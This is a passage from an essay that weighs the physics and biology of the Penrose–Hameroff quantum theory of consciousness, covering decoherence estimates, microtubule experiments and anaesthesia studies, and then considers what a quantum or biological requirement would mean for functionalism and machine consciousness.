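Even if collapse follows a non-computable law, a brain could use it only by keeping a superposition isolated until it collapses by itself. Penrose and Hameroff usually assume that collapse takes about 25 milliseconds. If the superposition becomes entangled with nearby molecules sooner, their randomness hides any useful pattern in the outcome. We should be able to work out from ordinary physics whether neurons can isolate a quantum state for that long.

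### Tegmark's calculation

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, compared how long superpositions in the brain survive with how long the brain's processes take. If decoherence is much faster than those processes, interference ends before it can affect what happens next, and a classical description is good enough.

A system can lose coherence long before it loses much energy. A grain moving through water slows down only after many collisions, because each molecule takes away a tiny part of its momentum. But if the grain is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, the first collision destroys the interference between them. Tegmark suspects that some claims about well-isolated states in the brain confused the time a system takes to lose energy with the time it takes to lose coherence.

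He began with a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting. When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow in through the membrane of its output fibre. For a fibre ten centimetres long and ten micrometres wide, with a thousandth of its surface uninsulated, he calculated that about a million ions enter. In the superposition, each of these ions is both inside and outside the membrane, at points about ten nanometres apart. The quantum wavelength of a passing ion or water molecule is only about 0.03 nanometres, so one collision would reveal which side an ion is on. A single ion would lose its coherence in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first collision comes a million times sooner, after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even without collisions, the electric forces from nearby ions would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

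These times are too short to take literally. The formula treats a collision as instantaneous, but a water molecule at body temperature needs about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds to travel 0.03 nanometres. The conclusion would hold even after a large correction, because a neuron takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to fire, two billion times longer than the molecule's travel time.

Tegmark then turned to microtubules. He used an existing model in which the electric dipoles of the tubulins point one way along part of the tube and the opposite way along the rest. The boundary, or kink, carries about 940 elementary charges and can travel along the tube. If it is in a superposition of two positions, it pulls on a nearby ion slightly differently in each. Decoherence occurs once the resulting difference in the ion's momentum exceeds the ion's own uncertainty in momentum, which is about √(mkT). This gives

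τ ≈ a³√(mkT)/(N g q² s).

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, N is the number of charges in the kink, q is the elementary charge, g is the constant in Coulomb's law and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. If a and s are both about 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, the formula gives a few times 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Tegmark states the result as roughly 10⁻¹³ seconds. A kink would take about five million times longer than Tegmark's figure to cross even a short microtubule. Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second.

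Tegmark also has an argument that doesn't depend on the details of microtubules. He says that if different conscious perceptions correspond to different patterns of firing, consciousness can't be quantum even if some part of the brain stays coherent for a long time, because that part will decohere as soon as it communicates with the neurons. This conclusion seems too strong. A laboratory quantum computer also loses its coherence when it outputs its answer, but the answer still depends on the earlier interference. Penrose and Hameroff's proposed alternation of isolated and classical phases would work the same way. Tegmark's argument does show that the neurons themselves don't stay in superpositions of different firing patterns.

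The physicist Henry Stapp argued, in Tegmark's summary, that the pattern of activity a brain settles into can depend on a few synapses, which in turn depend on the positions of a few calcium ions. Since these ions may be in superpositions, Stapp concluded that the brain should enter a superposition of many patterns. If he is right about this sensitivity, quantum chance could change what a person does. But on Tegmark's figures, the alternatives would stop interfering long before the patterns had formed, so the brain would be amplifying a random event rather than performing a quantum computation.

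### The reply from Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski

In a 2002 reply, Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski accepted Tegmark's result for whole neurons but said his microtubule calculation used the wrong superposition. Tegmark had considered a kink in two places along the tube, whereas in Orch OR, at least as it stood then, each tubulin is in a superposition of two shapes.

They therefore made three changes. They replaced 24 nanometres with the distance atomic nuclei move in Orch OR, about the width of a nucleus. Since τ is inversely proportional to s, this alone makes the superposition last about ten million times longer. They also treated tubulin as an electric dipole, which influences distant ions less than a net charge does, and allowed for water weakening electric forces. They calculated a lifetime of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still 250 to 2,500 times too short for a 25-millisecond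 event.

To close the gap, they suggested that a layer of ions around the microtubule, together with ordered water held in place by a protein gel, might hold disruptive ions further away. If so, coherence could last up to a thousand times longer, which would be enough. But nobody has shown that the layer does this. Its own ions also move randomly, and they are closer to the tubulin than the ions they are supposed to block.

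The width of a nucleus is also a doubtful choice of distance. The collapse rule depends on how far mass moves, but the surroundings respond mainly to how far charge moves. In the 1996 version of Orch OR, the nuclei move only because an electron does, and an ion outside would be affected by the electron's movement, which is several hundred thousand times larger. For one electron charge displaced by a nanometre, with an ion 24 nanometres away, Tegmark's formula gives a decoherence time of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Water would weaken the force and lengthen this time, but probably by a factor of less than a hundred.

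Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, repeated the calculation for a dipole with Tegmark's larger separation and obtained about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. (Their summary table has 10⁻¹⁶ for dipoles, but the values in their text give about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the table is probably wrong.) They also answered one of the 2002 objections, that coherence lasts longer at higher temperatures in Tegmark's formula, whereas real quantum states generally last longer at lower ones. Rosa and Faber explain that the formula applies only when the uncertainty in the nearby ion's position is small compared with its distance from the microtubule. At very low temperatures the uncertainty is too large, and a different formula applies, in which cooling makes coherence last longer. At body temperature the uncertainty is about a hundredth of a nanometre, so Tegmark's formula applies.

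Rosa and Faber conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they keep the idea of a quantum brain. They suggest that a coherent state grows until it is too large to remain isolated, and that the decoherence that then ends it produces the conscious moment. They recognise that this would remove the non-computable element Penrose wanted.

### Why more tubulins make the problem worse

The estimate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds comes from a formula for one tubulin's dipole, but a conscious event in Orch OR needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. If they are all in one superposition of two alternatives, information about any one of them is enough to distinguish the alternatives. Tegmark divided the time for a single sodium ion by a million for the same reason. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* calls this step strange, but it is correct for a superposition of all the ions being inside the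 neuron and all being outside.

Suppose that each tubulin's surroundings disturb it independently. For the whole group to stay coherent for 25 milliseconds, a single tubulin would have to be able to stay coherent for

2 × 10¹⁰ × 0.025 seconds = 5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 16 years. Penrose and Hameroff's later proposal of an event lasting only 10⁻⁸ seconds doesn't help, because it needs about 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins, and multiplying the two numbers again gives 5 × 10⁸ seconds.

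This calculation might not apply to a state that protects its information by spreading it over many tubulins, as error-correcting codes do in quantum computers. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski suggested that microtubules might correct errors through the overall pattern of their paths. But the state must also displace enough mass to collapse, so they would have to show that this displacement leaves no trace in the surroundings. The codes in quantum computers also work by repeatedly measuring and correcting errors, and nobody has found anything in a microtubule that does this.

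### Could metabolism keep a state coherent?

Living cells constantly take in energy, and *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* criticises Tegmark for leaving this out. A laser produces coherent light at room temperature because a power source replaces the energy it loses. In the 1960s the physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed that something similar happens in cells. *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* describes how metabolism feeds energy into many vibrations of a large molecule, which exchange energy with one another and with the surrounding water. Above a certain rate of supply, the surplus collects in the vibration with the lowest frequency and the whole molecule begins to oscillate as a unit, a state called a Fröhlich condensate.

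*Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology* reports accumulating experimental evidence for the effect in several proteins. But a molecule can vibrate in a regular, collective way without being in a superposition of two alternatives. "Coherent" can mean just that many parts stay in step, as in laser light, whereas a quantum computer also needs superpositions.

In 2009 Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and three colleagues tested whether a Fröhlich condensate could do what Orch OR required. *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness is not scientifically justified* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2013) summarises the results. The condensate would be extremely incoherent in the quantum sense. Even its classical effects would become significant only far from thermal equilibrium, with some parts of the system hotter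 than 500 kelvin, or about 230°C. A protein would not survive that temperature. The later experiments may show that collective vibrations are easier to produce than this suggests, but they don't resolve the problem of quantum incoherence.

Another suggestion is that heat might help. Craddock, Friesen and colleagues (2014), in *The feasibility of coherent energy transfer in microtubules*, cite evidence from photosynthesis that random thermal motion can help energy move between light-absorbing molecules, especially in the dry interior of a protein. A little disturbance can indeed free energy that would otherwise be stuck in one place. The comparison has weakened since then, because Hong-Guang Duan and colleagues found in 2017 that electronic coherence in one much-studied photosynthetic complex lasts only about 60 femtoseconds at room temperature. That may be long enough for energy to reach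 the next molecule, but it is about 400 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

### Biological objections

The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland raised some of the earliest biological objections in 1995. Besides the colchicine argument, they pointed out that cells throughout the body, including the liver, contain microtubules, and that there was little evidence of the ordered, ion-free water supposed to protect quantum states inside them. Penrose and Hameroff replied the same year in *What 'Gaps'?* Neurons arrange their microtubules unusually. In dendrites the tubes are short and run in both directions, whereas in axons nearly all of them point the same way. This gives Penrose and Hameroff a reason to expect neurons to be special, but it doesn't show that the water protects quantum states, and neurons also need this arrangement to send materials to the right places.

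Christof Koch and Klaus Hepp argued in a 2006 *Nature* essay that neurons can send one another only classical information. A signal crosses a synapse when thousands of transmitter molecules diffuse across a gap, and it travels along a fibre as thousands of ions cross the membrane. Both processes destroy quantum coherence. A quantum state inside one neuron could still influence when that neuron fires, but it couldn't extend to other neurons through ordinary synapses. Penrose and Hameroff's theory requires thousands of neurons to share one state, and the gap junctions they suggest as a route are also full of moving ions.

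Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues challenged the 1996 theory's proposed qubit, the protein tubulin switching between two shapes. The shapes could form a usable superposition only if the switch was a reversible vibration, but the researchers found that it involves an irreversible chemical reaction. Such a reaction releases products and heat into the water, which leaves a record there of what happened and ends the superposition.

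In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose instead list electric dipoles, magnetic dipoles and nuclear spins as possible qubits. Reimers and colleagues object that the electric dipoles come from London forces, the weak attractions between molecules whose electrons fluctuate together, and that these fluctuations don't provide the two definite states a qubit needs. Hameroff and Penrose don't explain how to make magnetic states insulated from the motion of the nuclei, or specify which nuclei would provide the nuclear spins. Reimers and colleagues also note that coherence involving the motion of electrons usually lasts between 10 femtoseconds and 30 picoseconds, and even 30 picoseconds is some 800 million times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

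They ask for three things before anyone takes the theory seriously: a precise description of the qubit's states, a way for these states to become entangled and be measured inside the cell, and a reason to expect the states to last. The request is reasonable, since Fisher's proposal was specific enough for other researchers to calculate how long the entanglement would last. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* accuses Hameroff and Penrose of changing their theory only to escape contrary evidence. That is harsh, since scientists ought to abandon a mechanism that fails, but the replacement is less specific than the original and so harder to test.

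### Energy migration in microtubules

Experiments on purified microtubules have since detected effects that need quantum mechanics to explain them fully. Four claims need separate evidence, because each may be true without the next: a quantum effect occurs in a microtubule, it lasts long enough to matter to a neuron, it carries out a computation, and it changes the timing of the neuron's firing.

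In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues studied tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and then emits light of a longer wavelength. An excited tryptophan can instead pass its energy to a neighbour. They added different amounts of a substance that removes the energy when it arrives, and measured how much sooner the tryptophan stopped glowing. The farther energy can travel, the less of this substance is needed to shorten the glow. They calculated that energy moved about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, farther than the standard theory of such transfers could explain. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this distance.

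A tubulin unit is about eight nanometres long, so the energy typically travels less than the length of one unit. Kalra and colleagues describe the process as hopping. Quantum mechanics determines the chance of each hop, but hopping doesn't require the energy to be in a superposition of many places. The failure of the standard theory allows for some brief coherence, but it might also mean that the model has the wrong distances or angles between the amino acids. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* mentions evidence of collective excitations in microtubules lasting five nanoseconds. However, an excited tryptophan normally stays excited for a few nanoseconds anyway, and how long it holds its energy is different from how long a superposition keeps its phase.

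The effect of the anaesthetics is the most interesting result for Hameroff, who predicted that these drugs would dampen quantum effects in microtubules. But a drug that binds inside a protein could move the amino acids slightly or absorb some of their energy, and either would shorten the distance the energy travels. Etomidate is also a poor example of a drug that works through microtubules. Rachel Jurd and colleagues showed in 2003 that changing a single amino acid in one type of receptor for the neurotransmitter GABA makes mice much less sensitive to etomidate. Comparing the drug's two mirror-image forms would be a useful test, because one is more than ten times as potent as the other. If energy migration matters to anaesthesia, the more potent form should reduce it at much lower concentrations.

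### Ultraviolet superradiance

In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported a related effect called superradiance. When several molecules share one excitation, their amplitudes for emitting light can reinforce one another, so the group emits faster than a single molecule. The researchers calculated how this would work in microtubules containing more than 100,000 tryptophans. They then tested purified samples at room temperature. Separate tubulins re-emitted about 11% of the ultraviolet light they absorbed, and microtubules re-emitted about 18%.

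An excited molecule either emits light or loses its energy as heat. If the rate of heat loss stayed the same, the rise from 11% to 18% means microtubules emitted light about 1.8 times as fast. This is in the predicted direction, though joining tubulins together might also have reduced the heat loss. A classical model of many small, coupled antennas gives a similar increase in emission when only one excitation is present, so the result is weak evidence of anything a quantum computer could use.

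Superradiance also shortens the life of an excitation, because the energy leaves faster. The same calculations allow "subradiant" states, in which the amplitudes cancel and the light escapes slowly. But the energy can still leave as heat, and the measurement of total light does not show that such a state lasted for milliseconds.

Both experiments used ultraviolet lamps or lasers, but the inside of the skull is dark. Exciting tryptophan takes about 4.4 electronvolts, roughly 165 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature, so random heat would almost never excite it. Splitting one ATP molecule releases only about half an electronvolt. Some reactions involving oxygen release more energy, and Babcock and colleagues suggest they may emit a little ultraviolet light. Researchers would have to find out how often this happens near microtubules and whether the neuron responds.

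### Rats that took longer to lose consciousness

In a 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues injected male rats with epothilone B, a drug that enters the brain and stabilises microtubules, or with the same liquid without the drug. The rats then breathed air with 4% isoflurane, and the researchers timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex, the tendency to turn over when placed on its back. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average. This is a large effect, 1.9 times the typical variation between measurements, but the group of rats was too small to estimate its size precisely. The researchers found that tolerance from repeated exposure to isoflurane didn't explain the delay.

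Khan and colleagues infer that isoflurane causes unconsciousness partly by acting on microtubules. They also cite reports that anaesthesia works less well in cancer patients who have received taxanes, another group of drugs that stabilise microtubules. But cancer and chemotherapy change many other things in the body, so the rat experiment is the better evidence.

Several explanations of the delay don't involve quantum states. The 4% isoflurane concentration is well above what would eventually make a rat unconscious, so the time to lose the reflex depends heavily on how fast the gas reaches the brain. A rat that breathes more slowly or pumps less blood will take longer, even if its neurons are just as sensitive to the gas. The researchers could measure sensitivity more directly by holding the gas at each of several lower concentrations until the amount in the brain is steady, then finding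 the concentration at which half the rats lose the reflex.

If epothilone B did make the brain less sensitive to isoflurane, microtubules could still produce the effect in several ordinary ways. They carry receptors, mitochondria and parts of synapses around the cell. Changing this transport could alter how strongly neurons respond to one another, and therefore how much isoflurane it takes to silence them. Isoflurane might also disturb the transport directly, and epothilone B, which stabilises microtubules, might partly protect it.

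A useful experiment would test whether epothilone B protects energy migration from isoflurane in purified microtubules. If it doesn't, the two findings probably have different causes. Even if it does, the drug may just be keeping isoflurane away from tubulin, so experimenters would still need to change energy migration without changing transport.

### Wiest's argument from the combined evidence

The neuroscientist Michael Wiest, who took part in the rat experiment, argued in 2025 that the evidence as a whole supports Orch OR. Anaesthetics bind to microtubules and reduce energy migration in them, and a drug that stabilises microtubules delays unconsciousness. Experiments on light from microtubules suggest that quantum effects can occur in them at ordinary temperatures. He also cites the MRI signals that Kerskens and López Pérez attributed to entanglement. Each result has an alternative explanation,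 but one theory that accounts for all of them might still be better than a separate explanation for each.

Wiest argues in *Penrose’s theory of consciousness supported by new quantum evidence* that the brain's warmth was never a conclusive objection to stable quantum states there. The objection comes from the fact that engineers usually have to cool quantum computers and superconductors far below freezing, but Wiest says physicists are now observing stable quantum states at much higher temperatures than they once expected. He is right that warmth alone doesn't rule out coherence. In very pure diamond, the spin of an electron at a suitable defect can stay coherent for more than a millisecond at room temperature. But the spin lasts that long because diamond's atoms are rigidly fixed and most of its nuclei have no spin. A protein is flexible and sits in salt water, so the diamond example gives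 little reason to expect similar times there. Wiest also accepts that useful quantum processing would require large numbers of atoms to act together, which is the hardest condition to meet.

How much the results support Orch OR depends on which of its claims they test.

| Result | Does a quantum effect occur? | Does it last 25 ms? | Does it compute? | Does it change neural firing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
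| Energy migration | Yes, though hopping may explain it | No, energy is lost within nanoseconds | Not tested | Not tested |
| Superradiance | Probably, though a classical model gives a similar effect | Not shown; superradiance shortens the excitation | Not tested | Not tested |
| Delayed anaesthesia in rats | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Behaviour changed, but firing was not measured |

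The optical effects occur in purified protein and the delay occurs in living rats, and no experiment has shown that one causes the other. Reimers and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2013 about earlier experiments on vibrations in microtubules. They argued that those observations couldn't be connected to the theory because its qubit wasn't defined, so nobody could tell which observations the qubits would produce.

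Several results together support Orch OR only if they are more likely under Orch OR than under its rivals. If isoflurane works partly by disturbing transport along microtubules, a classical mechanism, we would also expect anaesthetics to bind to microtubules and a stabilising drug to delay their effect. These findings therefore make it more likely that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, but they barely help to decide whether that role is quantum or classical. The effect of anaesthetics on energy migration favours Orch OR slightly, since Hameroff predicted it, but a drug bound close to a light-absorbing amino acid would often have this effect anyway.

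### Making a neuron respond to a quantum phase

A better experiment would change only the quantum state and see whether the neuron responds. The researchers would first need a candidate qubit in the microtubule, with two states that they could prepare and measure. They would then apply two short pulses of radiation to living neurons. The first would put the qubit into an equal superposition, and the second, a moment later, would make the two alternatives interfere. The chance of finding the qubit in one of its states would then be

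P = ½(1 + V cos φ),

where φ is the phase between the pulses, which the experimenters can choose. V is 1 if the superposition is fully intact when the second pulse arrives, and 0 if it has decohered.

A computer would choose the phase φ at random for each trial while an electrode recorded the neuron. The pulses would have the same energy for every φ, so they would heat the cell equally. If the firing rate rose and fell with cos φ, something in the cell would be responding to the phase. The response should disappear when the delay between the pulses exceeds the qubit's coherence time, which the researchers could measure separately. Repeating the test with longer delays would show whether the state lasts for 25 milliseconds or only for picoseconds.

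An ordinary oscillator, such as a vibrating protein, can also respond to the timing of two pulses, so the team would need independent evidence that the state is quantum. Neven and colleagues propose a preparatory test with two outside qubits that could provide such evidence.

Even then, the experiment would show only that a neuron can respond to a state that scientists created. To test whether neurons normally use such a state, the team could leave out the pulses and apply weak radiation with a randomly changing phase, tuned to the qubit's frequency, to destroy any existing coherence. Other neurons would receive equally strong radiation at a nearby frequency that heats the cell just as much but doesn't affect the qubit. If only the tuned radiation changed the neurons' firing, and did so at the dose needed to destroy the coherence, that would be good evidence that they had been using a quantum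 state.

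## What a restriction on hardware would show about functionalism

Suppose such an experiment succeeded, and neurons turned out to depend on a quantum state that ordinary electronics cannot reproduce. Whether this refuted functionalism would depend on why a mind needs the special hardware, though many people would conclude that it did.

### Roles and realisers

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes the role of a mental state from its realiser, the physical thing or process that fills the role. The role of a filament in an incandescent bulb is to glow white-hot for months without melting. Tungsten can fill this role, but iron melts long before it is hot enough. We still define a filament by what it does, and a functionalist can likewise define mental states by their roles while accepting that very few materials can fill them. A restriction on hardware contradicts functionalism only if it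 excludes something that fills the role.

The table covers four restrictions, each assumed to be real. "Digital machine" means an ordinary computer, and "quantum computer" means the standard kind that engineers are now trying to build.

| What a mind needs | Functionalism | Computational functionalism | Conscious digital machine | Conscious quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-computable function | Survives | False | Impossible | Impossible |
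| A quantum speed-up | Survives | Survives | Possible in principle, but far too slow | Possible |
| Chemistry that no other material can match | Survives | Probably false | Impossible | Impossible |
| A quantum property that adds nothing to what the system does | False | False | Impossible without the property | Possible if it has the property |

Functionalism is compatible with non-computable functions because a causal role need not be computable. Only a device that used the same unknown physics could fill a non-computable role. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem therefore applies to computational functionalism, and other functionalists could accept it. His and Hameroff's further claim that every organised collapse is a moment of experience belongs in the last row of the table, at least if something else could perform the same function without collapsing.

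If a mind needs a quantum speed-up, everything it does is still computation, so computational functionalism could be true even if no ordinary computer could ever finish the same computation.

The chemical case is less clear for computational functionalists. If the role of pain includes taking up and releasing certain molecules, as Cao's objection to neuron replacement suggests, no program has that role and computational functionalism is false. Alternatively, the role could be a computation that only living cells can carry out. Seth calls this view "computational biological naturalism" in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, and notes that its supporters would have to explain which computations these are and why only living systems can perform them. That is hard for ordinary computation, since a digital machine can run any program given enough time. The explanation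 would have to involve speed, energy or a broader notion of computing. In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, Shiller (2023) also accepts that a functionalist could think only living things have the right organisation, but considers the evidence for this limited, given what artificial neural networks can already do.

In the last row, two systems have the same inputs, outputs and internal states, and the same causal relations between them, but only one has the quantum property, and only that one is conscious. In that case functionalism is false, because filling the functional role isn't enough for consciousness. Similarly, a wine from the wrong region isn't champagne, however it tastes.

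A quantum property that fits this description is harder to find than it looks. Entangled qubits can win the CHSH game more often than unentangled ones can, so entanglement affects what a system does. A functionalist could include such correlations in the functional role that defines a mind, and "minds need entanglement" would then be a kind of functionalism with a very detailed role. Chandaria and colleagues raise the same possibility for every theory that ties consciousness to a material. Physics may describe particles only by how they behave and relate to one another, in which case a claim about what a brain is made of is also a claim about what its smallest parts do. A claim contradicts functionalism outright only if it implies that a substitute with all the same effects, at every level of detail, would still lack a mind.

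### Two ways to classify the restrictions

Campero and colleagues sort objections to digital consciousness by level and by degree of force. The levels are the input–output mapping, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. An objection has degree 1 if it challenges computational functionalism but leaves digital consciousness possible, degree 2 if it implies serious practical difficulties for digital consciousness, and degree 3 if it implies that digital consciousness is impossible.

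They classify Penrose's argument from Gödel as a degree 3 objection at the level of input–output mappings, and the claim that consciousness is intractable as a degree 2 objection at the same level. They classify Cao's argument from biological complexity as a degree 2 objection at the level of implementation. They also place the objection from quantum properties at that level, but its degree depends on whether a quantum computer counts as digital. If consciousness requires quantum computation, the objection has degree 1 if a quantum computer is digital and probably degree 3 if it isn't.

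This classification is useful for deciding whether a digital machine could be conscious. It is less useful for deciding whether functionalism is true, because people who disagree about functionalism can make objections of the same degree. Penrose's Gödelian argument has degree 3, and so does the theory that only a physically unified electromagnetic field can be conscious. A functionalist could accept Penrose's argument, but has to reject the field theory if the field matters for its own sake.

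Chandaria and colleagues distinguish between indirect and direct constraints. The first three rows of the table list indirect constraints, which exclude only machines that cannot fill the role. The last row lists a direct constraint, which excludes machines that do fill it. In their framework, theories of consciousness differ first over which level of organisation matters: behaviour, computation, the causal structure of the physical parts, the organism's maintenance of itself, or its dealings with its environment. A claim about materials is a "realisability constraint", a condition on what may fill the role at the level a theory already specifies, rather than another level. They treat Penrose and Hameroff's theory and Neven's as constraints on causal structure, since both require the parts of a system to affect one another through quantum processes.

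Neither kind of constraint restricts minds to brains. On a theory that requires quantum coherence, for example, a quantum computer might be conscious. The two kinds also have the same implications for any machine that fails to fill the role. They differ only for a machine that fills it by other means, and if no such machine is physically possible, no experiment could show which constraint is true.

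### Entanglement and the unity of experience

The best reason to think that a quantum property matters for its own sake is the unity of experience. When we watch a violinist, we see the bow move and hear the note in a single scene. The binding problem is how the brain combines signals from its different parts into one perception. Wellesley Magazine reports that Wiest is convinced that classical physics cannot solve it. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) claims that a quantum state in microtubules solves it.

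The argument is that, in classical physics, the complete state of a brain at an instant is a list of the states and positions of its parts. We may find it convenient to treat many neurons as one system, but nothing in the physics makes them one. An experience, however, really is one thing, however we group neurons, so it can't be a collection of separate classical states. An entangled state is a better candidate, because we cannot describe it by giving each part a state of its own.

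This challenges functionalism because a classical brain might do all the practical work of binding and, according to the argument, still lack something. It could combine signals from the eyes and ears well enough for us to describe the violinist, point to her and remember her.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), David Chalmers raises a general objection to quantum theories of this kind. He allows that quantum effects might help explain abilities such as integrating information. But he thinks it is no easier to explain why any quantum process should be accompanied by experience than why a neural one should. He suspects that people find these theories attractive partly because consciousness and quantum mechanics both seem mysterious.

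The objection shows that quantum physics has no special advantage in explaining why there is experience at all, but it leaves open whether minds need quantum states. Functionalists also have yet to explain why causal roles should come with experience. Supporters of the unity argument can also say that they are explaining only why there is one experience and not many. Entanglement at least resembles this unity more than a set of separate neurons does.

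Entanglement is an imperfect match for the unity of consciousness. Mitchell Porter, who worked for Hameroff for a year, writes in a forum post that it may provide too much unity, since the parts of a conscious self must be tied together but also distinct. Decoherence raises a related problem, because a brain constantly becomes entangled with the molecules around it. If each entangled system had one experience, yours would include the air in the room. Supporters could require the system to be isolated, as in Orch OR, but then isolation has to be part of the explanation of unity. David Pearce, who favours a quantum solution, says in *Non-Materialist Physicalism* that neither classical nor quantum physics seems to allow binding. He adds an assumption about the inner nature of physical things, so even on his view entanglement alone is not enough.

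If entanglement makes no difference to what a brain does, a brain without it would produce the same reports of a single, unified scene and the same papers about the binding problem. Our reports would then be no evidence that entanglement unifies experience. Supporters may answer that we know the unity of our experience directly and don't infer it from what we say. But the brain also produces our judgement that experience is unified, and on this view it would do so even without entanglement.

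Wiest's title shows that he wants to avoid this result, because it also claims a solution to the problem of epiphenomenalism. That problem is how consciousness could have any effects if physical processes already account for everything the body does. If the entangled state changes what the neurons do, his theory avoids the problem. But the state then has a causal role, and a functionalist can include it in the description of a mind.

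### The slicing problem

Another argument against functionalism uses a thought experiment about dividing a computer. Campero and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Chris Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson named it the "slicing problem" and described it for a computer that uses water flowing through pipes and gates instead of electric currents.

Suppose the water computer runs a program that is meant to produce an experience. Engineers slide a thin sheet lengthwise through every pipe and gate, so that half the water flows on each side. Both halves go through the same steps as before. There are now two complete computers, and so apparently two identical experiences, although neither the program nor the outputs have changed. It is unclear how many experiences there were when the sheet was halfway in, or why the sheet is needed at all. The water on each side was already flowing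 in the required pattern before the engineers inserted it. If a pattern of flow is enough for an experience, perhaps there were two all along, or thousands, depending on how finely we divide the water.

Whether two systems are entangled doesn't depend on how we label them, but entanglement also comes in degrees. Two qubits in a state that is almost entirely |00⟩, with a tiny amplitude for |11⟩, are only very slightly entangled. Counting subjects by entanglement therefore requires someone to choose a threshold, because if any amount were enough, nearly everything would belong to one subject. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy have themselves proposed electromagnetic fields, whose topology might provide natural boundaries, as the basis of a single experience.

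Functionalists can reasonably reply that the sheet matters because it lets the two halves behave independently. Before the slicing, the two halves of each flow pushed on each other, so blocking one half of a pipe would have affected the other. Afterwards, engineers could stop one computer and leave the other running. This is a difference in causal organisation even if nobody ever does so, because a system's organisation includes what it would do in other circumstances. Chalmers's reply to Putnam about the rock relies on the same idea.

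The reply needs a rule about what can count as a part of a system. Shiller argues that functionalists need such a rule anyway, since otherwise almost any object has the organisation of a mind under some strange way of dividing it up. He concludes that the parts that play the roles must have some integrity of their own. Such a rule may leave borderline cases while the sheet is going in. These cases are a problem for anyone who thinks the number of experiences must always be exact, but they are no worse than the borderline cases that come with degrees of entanglement.

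### Block's and Seth's biological versions

Block's case for a special realiser doesn't involve quantum mechanics. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, SelfAwarePatterns' summary of Block's 2025 paper, Block thinks most theories overlook the "subcomputational" processes that carry out the brain's computations. These processes might be necessary for consciousness even though a different process could carry out the same computations. His leading candidate is the electrochemical signalling of neurons, which release transmitters that open channels in other cells.

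Block's evidence comes from animals such as comb jellies, soft, transparent sea animals that can pass signals between nerve cells electrically, without chemical transmitters. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Block observes that purely electrical nervous systems have not led to any animal that is a plausible candidate for consciousness, whereas electrochemical ones have. This evidence is suggestive but weak, since comb jellies also lack a brain. Chemical synapses may also have led to complex animals because they are good at learning and flexible control, in which case they matter because of what they do.

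Block also rejects the neuron replacement argument because he thinks it assumes its conclusion. Seth reports him as saying that if consciousness depends on the material, the patient's experience would change during the operations. The patient might not notice, since a change in experience is different from an experience of change. Block's objection shows that the argument will not convince someone who already accepts his view, but it gives no independent reason to accept that view.

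Seth connects consciousness with staying alive. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and uses these predictions to keep the body within safe limits. Emotions are how this regulation feels. Even single cells rebuild their own parts and maintain their own boundaries, whereas a computer does nothing to produce or preserve itself. Some of a neuron's spikes may protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so the same spike could be both a signal and a form of self-maintenance.

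Seth sets out a weak and a strong version of the view. In the weak version, consciousness depends on a non-computational organisation that perhaps only living systems can have. This is like the chemical case in the table, and a functionalist can accept it. In the strong version, which he favours, consciousness depends on the living material itself. But he leaves open whether the material's special properties are patterns of activity at a finer scale. If they are, a functionalist can accept the strong version too.

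A 2026 keynote abstract from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology goes further and rejects Block's way of stating the dispute, on the grounds that role and realiser are inextricably related in living, conscious beings. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which of the two determines consciousness. If that is right, the table's last row may describe nothing that could exist in a living thing. But we could still ask whether an organism that maintained itself in the same way, but was made of different molecules, would be conscious. Seth doesn't restrict life to carbon, so he can't rule this out just because the molecules are different.

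His positive case makes it likely that human emotions depend on the regulation of a living body. It gives less support to the claim that every possible experience does, and he acknowledges that his arguments may be wrong.

### Would an exact simulation have a mind?

If a mind needs quantum hardware only for speed, an ordinary computer with enough memory could simulate everything the brain does, though each second of brain activity might take centuries. People disagree about whether the simulation would be a mind or only a description of one.

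John Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, supports the second answer. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. The replies are excellent, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rules and the notes. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and still not understand Chinese. But the memorised rules might support a second set of mental states that he has no access to, so asking him would not settle the matter. The argument is most persuasive to people who already doubt that such a system could understand.

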